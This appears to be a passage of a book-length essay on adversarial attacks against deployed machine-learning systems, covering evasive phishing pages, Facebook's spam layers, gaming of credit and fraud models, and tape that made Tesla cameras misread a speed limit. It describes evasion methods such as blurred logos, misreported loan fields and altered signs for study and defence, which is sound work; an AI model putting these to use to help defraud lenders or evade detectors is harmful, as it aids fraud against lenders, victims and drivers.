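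In July 2022, the system processed hundreds of thousands of inputs. The researchers looked only at pages imitating the 40 websites that phishers copied most, and found 9,174 that the system had marked as uncertain. Two of the researchers inspected screenshots of about half of these, 4,600 pages, before they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples and stopped. They set aside the other pages they inspected as merely different from the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo or, like Netflix, kept changing its background.

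The two authors then examined the 100 pages independently, met to settle disagreements, and counted the following changes:

| Change | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping or repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
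| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so many pages combined two or more changes. Most changes make the imitated company harder for the software to recognise. Blurring, cropping or stretching a logo can make text-recognition software misread the name in it, and removing the logo leaves the logo classifier with nothing to identify. Apruzzese and colleagues note that phishers have used tricks against text recognition for decades.

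Unlike the contest entries, these pages also look different to the victim, so a phisher who uses them to evade the detector may fool fewer people. Yuan, Hao and colleagues, in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, studied how users perceive such pages, and Yuan's doctoral thesis reports that people are more likely to notice evasive pages with typing errors.

The 100 pages don't show how often attacks succeed. The detector was unsure about them and passed them to analysts, so they confused it but did not necessarily reach any victims. The sample also leaves out every page that the detector confidently judged to be legitimate, so it would miss any attack that fooled the detector by a wide margin, whether made by hand or by calculation. The inspectors could also have taken a page with a calculated change for an ordinary one if the change was too small to see in a screenshot.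 The sample is therefore good evidence that simple changes confuse a commercial detector, but it is poorly suited to finding out whether any attackers use gradients.

### Why intent can only be inferred

These pages are adversarial examples only if their makers meant to fool a classifier, and a screenshot doesn't show intent. A phisher may have blurred a logo to defeat the classifier, or may have copied a small image and enlarged it. A missing logo may have been left out on purpose or through carelessness.

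Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they could be completely certain an attacker had used gradients only by asking the attacker. They call this a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a proof that nobody can realistically supply. Instead, they infer that an attacker would choose simple changes over heavy computation, because simple changes work and take little effort.

That inference is reasonable for most attackers but weaker for any single page. Earlier versions of the same page would help. If a phisher replaced a sharp logo with a blurred one soon after the detector blocked the first version, carelessness would be a much less likely explanation. The researchers had only single screenshots, without clean counterparts, but they have published all 100 so others can check the classifications.

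### Facebook's four layers

An attacker often has to do more than evade a classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how a spammer who wants to post a pornographic image with a link on Facebook has to get through four layers of defence.

The first of four checks looks for automation, such as scripts that send many requests in a short time. The second examines whether the person posting obtained the account legitimately or is using a fake or stolen one. The third compares the account's activity with that of ordinary users, including how quickly it acts and how it interacts with other accounts. Only the fourth examines the content, for example with models that detect nudity or hate speech. Research papers typically attack this last kind of model.

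The layers also make trial and error difficult. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked them, and rapid testing may trigger the first layer. A suspicious account may get a lower limit on how fast it can act, so an early mistake affects later attempts. Facebook may remove the post, ban the user, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait. Its response to the same post may also vary, so the spammer can't reliably compare an altered post with the original.

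One of the authors works for Meta, so this description draws on inside knowledge, but it gives no figures for how much spam each layer stops. It explains how such a system works and why a result against one model may not carry over to the whole system. It doesn't show that the system is hard to beat, and its authors caution that complexity doesn't guarantee security.

An attacker can also succeed without fooling the model. In one attack, researchers altered pictures so that each turned into a different image when the system resized it. The model correctly labelled the resized image, but the system gave the wrong answer for the picture the user had submitted. Tests on cars also need to distinguish the model's errors from the system's, because a misread sign matters only if the car acts on it.

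### What researchers were studying

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 to see whether research reflected such systems. Of the 1,549 papers (a total given in the slides for their 2023 conference talk), 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them, and 78 of those 88 considered only deep learning, which uses large neural networks. Many companies also use other methods, such as decision trees, especially for data stored in tables.

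Sixty-three percent of the 88 papers tested on images, while only 5 percent dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. A fifth experimented on real systems. Just over half tried to measure the resources an attack or defence requires, but only three gave a figure in money, and none measured human effort.

These counts show what researchers studied in those years, not what attackers were doing. Deep learning was still relevant to practice, since the commercial phishing detector in the same study relied on it. The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that the research offered little guidance on how much an attack on a whole system would cost a real attacker.

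### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, which held over 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They say in their slides that they found no evidence of real incidents involving adversarial examples.

This absence is weak evidence. An attack gets into the database only if someone notices it, understands what happened and reports it, and a successful evasion is one that the target failed to notice. The paper's own study shows how much the database misses. In one company's logs for a single month, the researchers found 100 pages that seemed designed to evade its detector, after checking only half of the uncertain ones. If the database misses that many simple attacks, it could miss calculated ones too. The paper's conclusion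 is more cautious than its title, and says that real attackers may compute gradients after all, "but we cannot prove it yet".

The argument from cost is stronger. The paper quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why he should prioritise adversarial examples when so many more common attacks already get past detection. He thought the main expense was building a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognisable pattern, rather than the calculation, and he expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them on a large scale. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that this applies to attackers who operate at scale, whereas in many research papers the attacker is subtle. Someone who wants to get a single file or page past one valuable target's defences has less need to vary the attack.

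Later work on network intrusion detection, which looks for signs of an attack in network traffic, mostly agrees with the title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) treats simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as the most practical attacks, and gives several reasons why gradient attacks are impractical in this field. Outsiders can't see the model's gradients, and the system isn't built to answer their queries. The features are also closely linked, so an attacker can't freely change one without affecting others. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion, particularly for models that keep changing.

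These are sound reasons to expect few gradient attacks on such systems, but they add little evidence about what attackers have actually done. Both papers cite work by Apruzzese and various colleagues on that point, so the three papers reporting that nobody has found such an attacker are relying on roughly one search.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines attacks that others had presented as real. Most of its examples come from MITRE's catalogue. In some, academics attacked production systems without malice, and it's often unclear who else would want to carry out such an attack or why. The Proofpoint case, the work of security consultants, has the same limitation.

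Some evidence suggests that laboratory results overstate the threat to services in use. Wu et al. (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, note that recent papers report success rates above 95 percent with fewer than 1,000 queries against image classifiers. When they attacked commercial cloud services directly, the attacks were less effective than those papers suggest. They attribute the difference to common mistakes in how researchers test attacks.

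*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) studies a gradient-based attack on the malware detection used by Gmail. This suggests that such attacks could also affect models outside the laboratory, although here too the attackers were researchers. Even if real attackers don't compute gradients, they could still automate the search. A program could make random changes, measure how the model responds, keep the best result and repeat, though it would search less efficiently than one with gradients.

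The title's claim could therefore be true even if many attackers used automated attacks, because an attack can be automated without computing gradients. The entrants who made 9,982 and 110,222 queries show that people do turn to brute repetition when nothing stops them. To find out how common this is among criminals, researchers would need the tools that criminals use, or records of their queries. Apruzzese and colleagues call for forensic methods that could identify how an attacker made a given input. Until such methods exist, a blurred logo in a detector's logs could come from a guess, a program's random search or a poor copy of the original image.

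## Changing fields in credit and fraud records

A loan applicant has much less freedom to change a model's input than a phisher, who can write almost anything into a web page as long as it still looks right to the victim. The lender's model takes one row of a table as input, and the applicant supplies only some of the values in it. The rest come from the lender or from a credit bureau, which keeps records of how people have repaid past debts. Models that detect card fraud use similar rows, one for each payment.

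### Why a table row is not an image

Every pixel in an image is a number in the same range, and the result is still an image if any of them change slightly. Researchers therefore usually limit attacks on images by the size of the change. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* that this limit doesn't work for tables, because even small changes can break the structure of the data.

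The fields of a table have types. The number of open accounts must be a whole number, and the type of card must come from a fixed list. Software usually stores a field like card type as several columns, one for each option, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others, so an attack designed for images might produce a card that is 0.6 Visa and 0.4 Mastercard. Fields also have ranges, so a payment can't be negative. Some fields depend on others, so an applicant can't have more open accounts than total accounts.

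The instalment on a loan depends on three other fields at once. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, a set of tests for fraud and credit models, enforce the standard formula:

instalment = L × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

The monthly instalment on a loan is L × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1), where L is the amount of the loan, r is the monthly interest rate and t is the number of months. For a loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1 percent a month, (1.01)³⁶ is 1.43077, so the instalment is 10,000 × 0.0143077 / 0.43077 = 332.14. If an attacker cuts only the loan amount, to 9,500, the instalment must fall to 315.54. A record that still shows 332.14 describes a loan that can't exist, and the lender's software can reject it before the model scores it.

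A feasible input is one that could exist in real life and would pass the lender's validity checks. A mutable field is one the attacker can change. An attack on a record must change only mutable fields and produce a feasible input, and meeting one condition doesn't guarantee the other. A record with no late payments is feasible, but an applicant who has paid late can't delete the late payments from the bureau's files. He can enter a loan amount of −500, but the resulting record isn't feasible.

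### An application edited by hand

Suppose a man wants to borrow 10,000 for his wedding, over 36 months at 1 percent a month. He earns 2,500 a month and has made one late payment in the past two years. An invented lender scores him like this:

score = 700 − 6 × (instalment as a percentage of monthly income) − 50 × (late payments in the past two years) + 20 if the loan is for home repairs

The lender accepts anyone who scores 590 or more. The instalment of 332.14 is 13.3 percent of the applicant's income, so he scores 700 − 79.7 − 50 = 570.3 and the lender turns him down.

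A tester playing this applicant first sorts the fields by who fills them in. The applicant chooses the amount, term and purpose, and states his income. The lender sets the interest rate, which is the same for all its loans, and calculates the instalment. The bureau reports the late payments. The tester then makes one change at a time and works out the new score.

| Change to the application | Score | Feasible? | Can the applicant do it? |
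|---|---|---|---|
| None | 570.3 | Yes | |
| Instalment changed to 240, nothing else | 592.4 | No, it doesn't match the loan | No |
| Late payment deleted | 620.3 | Yes | No |
| Loan cut to 9,500, instalment now 315.54 | 574.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Term extended to 60 months, instalment now 222.44 | 596.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Purpose changed to home repairs | 590.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Monthly income changed to 3,400 | 591.4 | Yes | Yes, if nobody checks |

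Five of the six changes bring the score above 590, but the applicant can't carry out the first two. A tester who looked only at the scores would report all five as successful attacks. Of the remaining three, some involve lying and some may not involve fooling the model.

### Misreporting, gaming and real improvement

An applicant who lists the purpose of a wedding loan as "home repairs" is misreporting, as is one who claims an income of 3,400 while earning 2,500. But if the applicant has found a better-paid job and now earns 3,400, the higher score is correct. The true and false income claims produce identical records, so no model could tell them apart from this row alone, and the lender would have to ask for a payslip.

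An applicant can extend the loan term without lying. Suppose the lender charges nothing for early repayment, and he asks for 60 months but plans to pay 332.14 a month and finish in 36. Every field is true and his monthly burden is unchanged, but his score rises by 26 points. This is gaming, and it fits the definition of an adversarial example because his real ability to repay hasn't changed.

If he does take the full 60 months, it is less clear whether he has fooled the model. The lower instalment really is easier to afford, but he will pay about 1,390 more in total and has two more years in which he could lose his job. To call his higher score a mistake, the lender would need to know how often otherwise similar borrowers default on loans of each length.

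*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) gives real examples of all three. When officials use a household's possessions to decide who gets aid, people have a reason to hide them. In Indonesia, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16 percent in a later survey. By contrast, a student who studies for an exam improves both the mark and the knowledge it measures. Some cases are harder to classify. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, one of the five most common reasons people gave for saving money in digital accounts was to qualify for a bigger loan. They were trying to raise a score, but the savings may also help them repay.

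Researchers study gaming under the name strategic classification, after a 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues. In the basic version, a lender chooses a scoring rule, and each applicant then changes their record if the expected gain exceeds the cost. The lender tries to choose a rule that still works after applicants have responded to it.

A lender can easily correct for gaming if everyone games equally well. If every applicant to the invented lender could easily add 20 points, it could raise its threshold from 590 to 610 and accept exactly the same people as before. But an honest applicant who scored 600 and refused to game the rule would now lose the loan. If some applicants can add 40 points and others none, no single threshold will reproduce the original decisions.

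*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a revised version of the economists' earlier paper, reports that Hardt and colleagues proved that finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in general, but found an efficient method for certain kinds of costs. A lender using such a method has to know what it costs people to change each field, which the three economists set out to measure.

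### Paying people to game a score

Several lenders in Kenya offer loans through apps that compute a credit score from a customer's phone use. About 27 percent of Kenyan adults owed money on a digital loan when Björkegren and colleagues ran their experiment. They built an app that collected similar data and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to install it. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so the app paid people according to its guess about a personal characteristic, such as their income. The participants had already answered a survey, so the researchers could compare each guess with the true answer.

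The app recorded when people called or texted, where they went and which apps they used, but not what they said or wrote. In some weeks, participants could use their phones as they liked, which showed their normal behaviour. In others, the app offered randomly chosen participants money for doing one thing more often, such as 3 shillings for each text they sent, up to 250 shillings. A large response meant that the behaviour was easy to change. The researchers had held focus groups to find the easiest ways to change each behaviour, and they discussed these methods with participants at the start.

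They assumed the cost rises with the square of the change. Making d more calls than usual in a week costs ½αd², where α measures how hard it is to change the number of calls. If the scoring rule pays β cents per call, the participant's profit is βd − ½αd², which is greatest when d = β/α. If the rule instead deducts β cents per call, the participant does best by making β/α fewer calls than usual.

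The next table gives the estimated α for four behaviours and the payments under two rules for guessing who has a high income. The standard rule comes from an ordinary statistical method that assumes people won't change their behaviour, while the robust rule accounts for the measured costs.

| Behaviour | Cost (α) | Standard rule (cents each) | Robust rule (cents each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.591 | +0.625 | +0.542 |
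| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.038 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.058 | 0 | −0.121 |

Under the standard rule, a typical participant would be expected to make about one extra call a week (0.625/0.591) and send about 11 fewer texts (0.395/0.035). The robust rule deducts much less for texts, so the same participant would be expected to send only about three fewer. It also drops texts received, which are nearly as easy to change as texts sent.

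Participants also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. One at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times as easy as one at the 10th, and those who described themselves as good with technology found it about 10 percent easier. Complicated measures, such as how much the length of someone's calls varied, were harder to change than simple averages.

In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted that they had a high income, and similar rewards for seeming intelligent or active on the phone. Some participants saw only the goal, while others also saw the rule and a calculator that showed how much each change would earn them.

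People who saw the rule made about 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts a week, both of which the rule rewarded. People who saw only the income goal tended to do the opposite, making about 7 fewer calls and sending 14 more texts. These averages are too noisy to rule out chance, but they fit the idea that people can't reliably game a score using common sense without trial and error.

The results for accuracy are clearer. Across all three goals, the standard rule's typical error rose from $4.00 when participants couldn't see the rule to $4.93 when they could, an increase of 23 percent. The robust rule's typical error was $4.31 when participants could see it, 13 percent less than the standard rule's $4.93. Björkegren and colleagues give similar figures in the revised paper, where showing people the rule increases the error by 23 percent for the standard rule and 9.3 percent for the robust one.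 The standard errors are 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

This is strong evidence that people without technical training can make a scoring rule less accurate once they know how it works. It is weaker evidence about real credit scores, because each rule used only three behaviours, so that participants could understand it, and the income rule was poor before anyone tried to game it. Phone use explained less than 2 percent of the differences in participants' incomes. A better rule might lose more or less of its accuracy, depending on how easily people could change the behaviours it used.

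Lenders often rely on keeping their rules secret and retraining their models. Secrecy may not last, particularly where the law requires lenders to explain automated decisions. Retraining can also fail. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a lender that retrained its model after each round of gaming, using only the latest data. The lender kept switching between relying on an easily faked feature and discounting it, much like the spam filter Dalvi and colleagues had simulated. A lender that learned from all earlier rounds improved, but needed more than a thousand rounds to come close to the robust rule.

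The researchers designed this simulation to show how ordinary methods can fail, but the robust rule was less accurate when nobody gamed the rules. Its average squared error was 9.2, compared with 0.27 for the ordinary rule. A lender that expects little gaming could therefore lose accuracy by preparing for too much of it.

### Automated attacks that follow the rules

The attacks in FraudBench are all automated, and the main one uses the model's gradients. They change the data directly rather than through an application form. They show how much the treatment of invalid records and immutable fields affects the result, but not what a person could achieve by hand.

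Zeng and colleagues trained neural networks on public data about loans and card payments. They ran the same attack in three ways, with the same limit on the size of the changes. In the first, the program could alter any field, and the researchers discarded invalid records afterwards. In the second, the program repaired the record after every step, for instance by recalculating the instalment. In the third, it also left alone any field that a real attacker couldn't change. The table shows how many valid records changed the model's prediction, averaged over three runs.

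| Data | Invalid records discarded afterwards | Records repaired during the attack | Repaired, and only mutable fields changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (loans) | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov (simulated card payments) | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

With the first method, the attack changed many predictions on the Lending Club data, but nearly all of its records broke a rule because it wasn't designed to produce valid ones. This made the model look almost impossible to fool. Once the program followed the rules, it succeeded on 2,832.3 records, or about one in ten of those tested.

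The attack did better on Lending Club when it could change fewer fields, apparently because fewer of the resulting records were invalid. In the second method, the program repaired only the instalment, so it could still break other rules, and about 27 percent of the records that changed the prediction were invalid. Including those records, it changed roughly 2,830 predictions, almost exactly as many as in the third method. Restricting the program to mutable fields kept it from breaking the other rules without making it less able to change predictions. The model evidently relied heavily on fields that borrowers fill in themselves.

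On IEEE-CIS, the same restriction cut the count from 93.7 to 4.3 because the program could no longer change many of the fields that affected the prediction. Zeng and colleagues call their list of mutable fields for this dataset conservative, so a fraudster who could change more fields than they assumed might do better.

None of these figures measures how many bad loans or fraudulent payments would get through. Zeng and colleagues count a success whenever the prediction changes, in either direction, so the total can include reliable borrowers whom the model starts to reject, a result no applicant would want. A manual tester should count only changes that help the attacker.

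Discarding invalid records also changed which model looked best. Zeng and colleagues ran another attack, which needs no gradients, against a neural network, a model made of decision trees and a combination of several models. When the attack could produce invalid records on the IEEE-CIS data, the neural network held up best and the decision trees worst. After the researchers discarded those records, the order reversed. On Lending Club, discarding them changed the best model from the decision trees to the combination.

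The second ranking, however, mostly shows which model works best on ordinary data, not which is most robust, because so few attacked records were left to affect the score. Zeng and colleagues scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well it ranked the rare bad records above the others. After they discarded the invalid records, the neural network scored 0.432 on IEEE-CIS, compared with 0.433 under no attack. They didn't run this attack with repairs, so their results don't show which of the three models would do best against an attacker who follows the rules.

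A real form usually prevents invalid records, because it recalculates the instalment and offers only permitted categories. A spreadsheet has no such protection, so the safest approach for a tester editing one is to recalculate every dependent field after each change. A failed attack is weak evidence that the model is secure, because someone else can try a better method than the poor one that produced the 3.7 successes on Lending Club.

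AURORA, a testing tool by Silva and colleagues, handles implausible records differently. It measures how far each altered record is from the original and gives less weight to those beyond a set distance, with an extra penalty if they are also invalid. This lets users compare many attacks on one scale. But an invalid record still gets some weight, whereas a lender's form would reject it. For a claim about a particular lender, it makes more sense to count invalid records as failures.

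Validity checks alone don't stop an attacker whose changes pass them. Zeng and colleagues tested a common defence that pulls extreme values back to within three standard deviations of the average. On Lending Club, the model scored 0.105 under attack with or without this defence. Training the model on attacked records raised its score to 0.316, slightly higher than the ordinary model's 0.308 under no attack.

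### Which fields a borrower controls

Zeng and colleagues built on TabularBench, a more general benchmark for models that use tabular data. They describe it as providing rules for each dataset, attacks that respect those rules, and a large public ranking of neural networks. It focuses less on the decision-tree models that many fraud teams use, and less on the difference between what a fraudster controls and what a bank controls.

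It isn't always obvious which fields a borrower could plausibly alter. FraudBench and *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) both attack models trained on Lending Club data and let the attacker change only such fields, but their lists differ. Niewzwaag and colleagues include the borrower's credit card balance and the share of available credit in use, which they treat as self-reported, but keep the loan's amount and term fixed. In FraudBench, Zeng and colleagues let borrowers choose the amount and term but don't let them change credit-bureau records.

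Both lists could be right for different lenders, since one lender might ask applicants for their card balance and another might get it from a credit bureau. A tester should therefore find out where each value comes from rather than guess from the column's name.

Changing only mutable fields also doesn't guarantee a feasible record. Niewzwaag and colleagues let their program change a borrower's income and debt-to-income ratio separately, but if income rises and the debts stay the same, the ratio has to fall. They acknowledge that their attacks don't fully capture such rules or the checks a lender would carry out.

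Even with these limits on the attacker, the models missed more borrowers who went on to default. A simple statistical model flagged 76 percent of these borrowers on unaltered records, but only 56 percent under the most damaging attack, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the threshold.

Training on attacked records helped, but part of the benefit may not carry over to human attackers. One automated attack shifted the defaulters' fields by a fixed amount. After training on examples of it, the same kind of model flagged 87 percent of attacked defaulters, more than the ordinary model had flagged without any attack. Niewzwaag and colleagues think the trained model had learned to recognise the shift itself. Borrowers who each make up a different income wouldn't leave such a regular pattern. The training didn't help against random changes to the same fields. The trained model flagged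 69 percent of defaulters, compared with 74 percent for the ordinary model.

The researchers repeated the study on data from Prosper, another lending marketplace. They measured each model by the chance that it would rank a random borrower who repaid above a random one who defaulted, so guessing would score 0.5. The attacks lowered the neural network's score from about 0.90 to between 0.86 and 0.88 on Lending Club, and from 0.70 to as low as 0.55 on Prosper. Training on attacked records again worked best against the attack used in training, and gave little protection against random changes.

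### Measuring the attacker's budget in money

Most of these studies rescale every field to make the numbers comparable, then limit the size of the changes an attack can make. Niewzwaag and colleagues let two of their attacks move each mutable number by up to a tenth of its range. Yearly incomes in their original data go up to $8.7 million, so a tenth of the range would be about $870,000. They removed implausible values before running the attacks, but the example shows how a single extreme record could make a seemingly small limit allow very large changes.

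The size of a change is also a poor guide to how much it burdens the borrower. The wedding borrower could get his loan by cutting it to about 7,500, a reduction of 25 percent, or by extending the term from 36 months to 60, an increase of 67 percent. The longer term costs him nothing if he repays early, while the smaller loan leaves him 2,500 short for the wedding. A tester who looked for the smallest change would choose the smaller loan, which the borrower is less likely to accept.

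Kireev and colleagues propose budgets based on what each change costs the attacker. Zeng and colleagues suggest that future tests use money and profit instead of distance. A fraudster who expects to make 300 from a stolen card won't spend 400 disguising the payment, even if the disguise would easily fool the model. The budget should also include the attacker's time, which the organisers of the phishing contest didn't record.

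Measuring the costs is hard, and few testers can run a field experiment like the one in Nairobi. Björkegren and colleagues tried a cheaper method. They asked 177 people, including academics, research staff and online workers in the United States, to predict how much Kenyans would change each behaviour if paid to. The predictions underestimated the costs of changing the behaviours, but the estimated costs had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured ones. Such predictions could therefore help a tester decide which fields to try first, though they wouldn't give a reliable cost for changing any of them.

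## Tape on speed-limit signs and tests across car makes

Many cars have a camera behind the windscreen that reads road signs and shows the speed limit on the dashboard. An attacker can alter a sign, but he doesn't choose the pictures the camera takes of it. These change with distance, angle and light as the car approaches, so an alteration that works in one picture may fail a second later.

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues published a way around this, using an algorithm to search for stickers that would work across many views of a sign. A few black and white stickers made a classifier label a stop sign as a 45 mph speed-limit sign. The target was a research classifier, and no car acted on its output, although CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape* and MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* both describe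 this as fooling a self-driving car.

Researchers at the security company McAfee then spent 18 months trying to fool a car as well as a classifier. *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes how they started with stickers with calculated designs and ended up using a strip of tape.

### Calculated stickers in the laboratory

McAfee's *Introduction and Application of Model Hacking* describes how the researchers first built their own classifier, which viewed signs through a webcam. They used a public collection of traffic-sign images and reported that the classifier coped well with odd angles, changing light and partly hidden signs. Because they had access to its internals, they could calculate which colours, sizes and positions of stickers would mislead it. One set of stickers made it label a stop sign "Added Lane".

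The researchers then switched to speed-limit signs, because cars at the time didn't brake for stop signs, but some passed the speed limit on to other functions. The classifier recognised an ordinary 35 mph sign with about 96 percent confidence, and it still got the number right when they placed stickers at random. When they placed stickers in calculated positions, it misread the sign as 45 mph. The same attack also fooled three well-known image classifiers.

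### From four stickers to one strip of tape

The researchers targeted the EyeQ3, a camera system made by Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance technology to many carmakers. They tested it in two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, without knowing how the camera system's model worked. They put their stickers on a 35 mph sign, and the Model X displayed a limit of 85. McAfee says the attack worked almost immediately and was easy to repeat.

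The researchers then reduced the number of stickers to see when the attack would stop working. They had started with four, in the only positions that fooled the webcam classifier. The car still misread the sign even when all that remained was a piece of black electrical tape about two inches long, which extended the middle bar of the 3.

The researchers reduced an optimised attack to one that can be made by hand, much as the owner of the party house stripped down her listing. A person can see without computing a gradient that a 3 with a longer middle bar looks more like an 8, so someone with a roll of tape could have started from that idea.

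The reduction also makes it less clear why the four stickers worked. McAfee presents the result as a case of transfer, but if the tape alone is enough, the camera may have been reacting to a misshapen digit rather than to the calculated pattern. In the laboratory examples that McAfee shows, the classifier read 35 as 45, whereas the car read it as 85, so the two systems may not have been making the same mistake. Driving the car past signs with equally large stickers in random places would help settle the question, but McAfee describes that comparison only for the laboratory classifier.

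### From a wrong number to a faster car

A wrong speed limit on the dashboard is a nuisance, but it becomes dangerous if the car acts on it. The researchers found Tesla owners on a forum disagreeing about whether the cruise control could use speed-limit signs. Tesla's release notes suggested that it could, because they stated that drivers could set the cruise control to the speed determined by Speed Assist, a function Tesla had introduced in 2014.

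The attack required a car with both functions, and it seemed to work only with the first version of the cruise control. The driver also had to double-tap a lever to switch the cruise control on after the camera had misread the sign, so the tape could not speed up a car that was being driven manually. Ratchet+Wrench's *Researchers Trick Tesla into Speeding* quotes Steve Povolny, who led the research group, as saying that his team couldn't explain why the order of these steps mattered because the system was closed.

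Stumpf (2020), in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, describes the demonstration. The car is rolling slowly and displaying 85 when the driver switches on the cruise control, and the car accelerates. The driver brakes at about 50 mph, so the car never reaches 85. MIT Technology Review's statement that both cars sped up by 50 miles per hour seems to refer to the change in target speed, from 35 to 85.

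Other parts of the system would also limit the harm. Stumpf points out that the cruise control responds mainly to the car in front, so the tape couldn't make a Tesla drive into stopped traffic. McAfee expected that most drivers would notice the acceleration and brake.

### How often the tape worked, and on which cars

McAfee's published test matrix covers 125 runs on the Model X over four days, with several arrangements of stickers, according to The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020). The researchers tested the strip of tape in 43 of these runs, and the camera read 85 in 25 of them, or 58 percent. The attack's success depended on this misreading, because each time it occurred, the cruise control set the wrong speed when the driver double-tapped the lever.

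The 43 runs give a reasonable estimate of how reliably the tape worked on that car, but not on other cars, for which there is much less evidence. McAfee tried a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera and failed to fool it, but described this testing as very limited. Newer Teslas no longer used Mobileye's cameras, and McAfee thought they didn't read speed-limit signs. Audi, Mazda, Nissan and others had also used the EyeQ3, but Stumpf knew of no similar test on their cars.

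Reports of how many cars were at risk vary widely. The Register says that more than 40 million vehicles had an EyeQ3, but McAfee gives that figure for Mobileye's cameras in general. Stumpf estimates from Mobileye's sales that at most 5.7 million vehicles had the EyeQ3, including about 50,000 Teslas. The number at risk could be lower still, because other makes may have been harder to fool than the Model X, and many of them may not have linked the camera to the cruise control.

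McAfee informed Tesla of its findings on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October, and published them on 19 February 2020. Neither company planned to change the cameras already on the road, though Mobileye said its newer versions handled such signs.

### Would the tape fool a driver too?

Mobileye dismissed the finding, telling reporters that a person could also read the altered sign as 85. According to MIT Technology Review, the company didn't consider this an attack on its camera. In a statement that CBS News published, Mobileye said that it had designed the system to support human drivers, and that autonomous cars would check camera data against other sources, such as maps.

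Even if people misread the sign too, the tape hasn't changed its true label, because the road authority sets the limit. This differs from the film reviews, where some of the crowdworkers changed the actual sentiment. Under Goodfellow's definition, the misreading therefore still counts as a mistake. Mobileye's objection is more relevant to the cause, since a digit that misleads people as well as cameras is simply hard to read and reveals little about weaknesses specific to machine learning.

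McAfee says that many people who saw the sign didn't realise anyone had altered it, but this doesn't show which number they read. Some may have read 35 and overlooked the tape, while others may have read 85 and seen nothing odd about the digit. To find out, a researcher could show drivers the sign for a second and ask them for the number.

A driver who misread the sign would probably still doubt a limit of 85 on an ordinary street. A car could similarly check the number against a map or the previous limit, which would protect it from the tape without changing the model that reads the digits.

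### Published attacks on four newer cars

McAfee found a weakness in one generation of one supplier's cameras. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues asked whether published sticker attacks work on commercial cars more generally. They presented the study at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2025.

They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, each from a different one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. To protect the makers, they call the cars C1 to C4 and give only a list of five models that includes the four. C1 displays stop signs, C3 and C4 display speed limits, and C2 displays both, which makes five car-sign pairs.

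The researchers chose three optimised attacks that had already worked on models other than the ones used to design them. Eykholt and colleagues published the first, RP2, in a 2018 paper that followed their work on classifiers. The second, SIB, dates from 2019, and the third, FTE, from 2022. McAfee's tape makes a camera misread a sign, but these stickers are meant to hide the sign from the camera, so that the car displays none.

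None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers, with advice from the teams. Before trying the attacks on cars, they checked that each one worked on the kind of model its inventors had used to design it, at the same distances.

| Attack | Original success rate | Rebuilt version | Original success rate on other models | Car tests in which it worked |
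|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 60.5% | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Without this check, any failure could be due to a bad copy. Two of the copies closely matched the originals, and the copy of SIB did better. But this doesn't show that the copies would transfer as well as the originals. When Wang and colleagues later tried the copies on six other research models, FTE succeeded in only 35.7 percent of camera frames, compared with 89.8 percent in its original paper. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the target models were different, but a weaker copy could be part of the reason FTE failed on the cars. RP2 transferred better than its original paper reported, at 42.6 percent.

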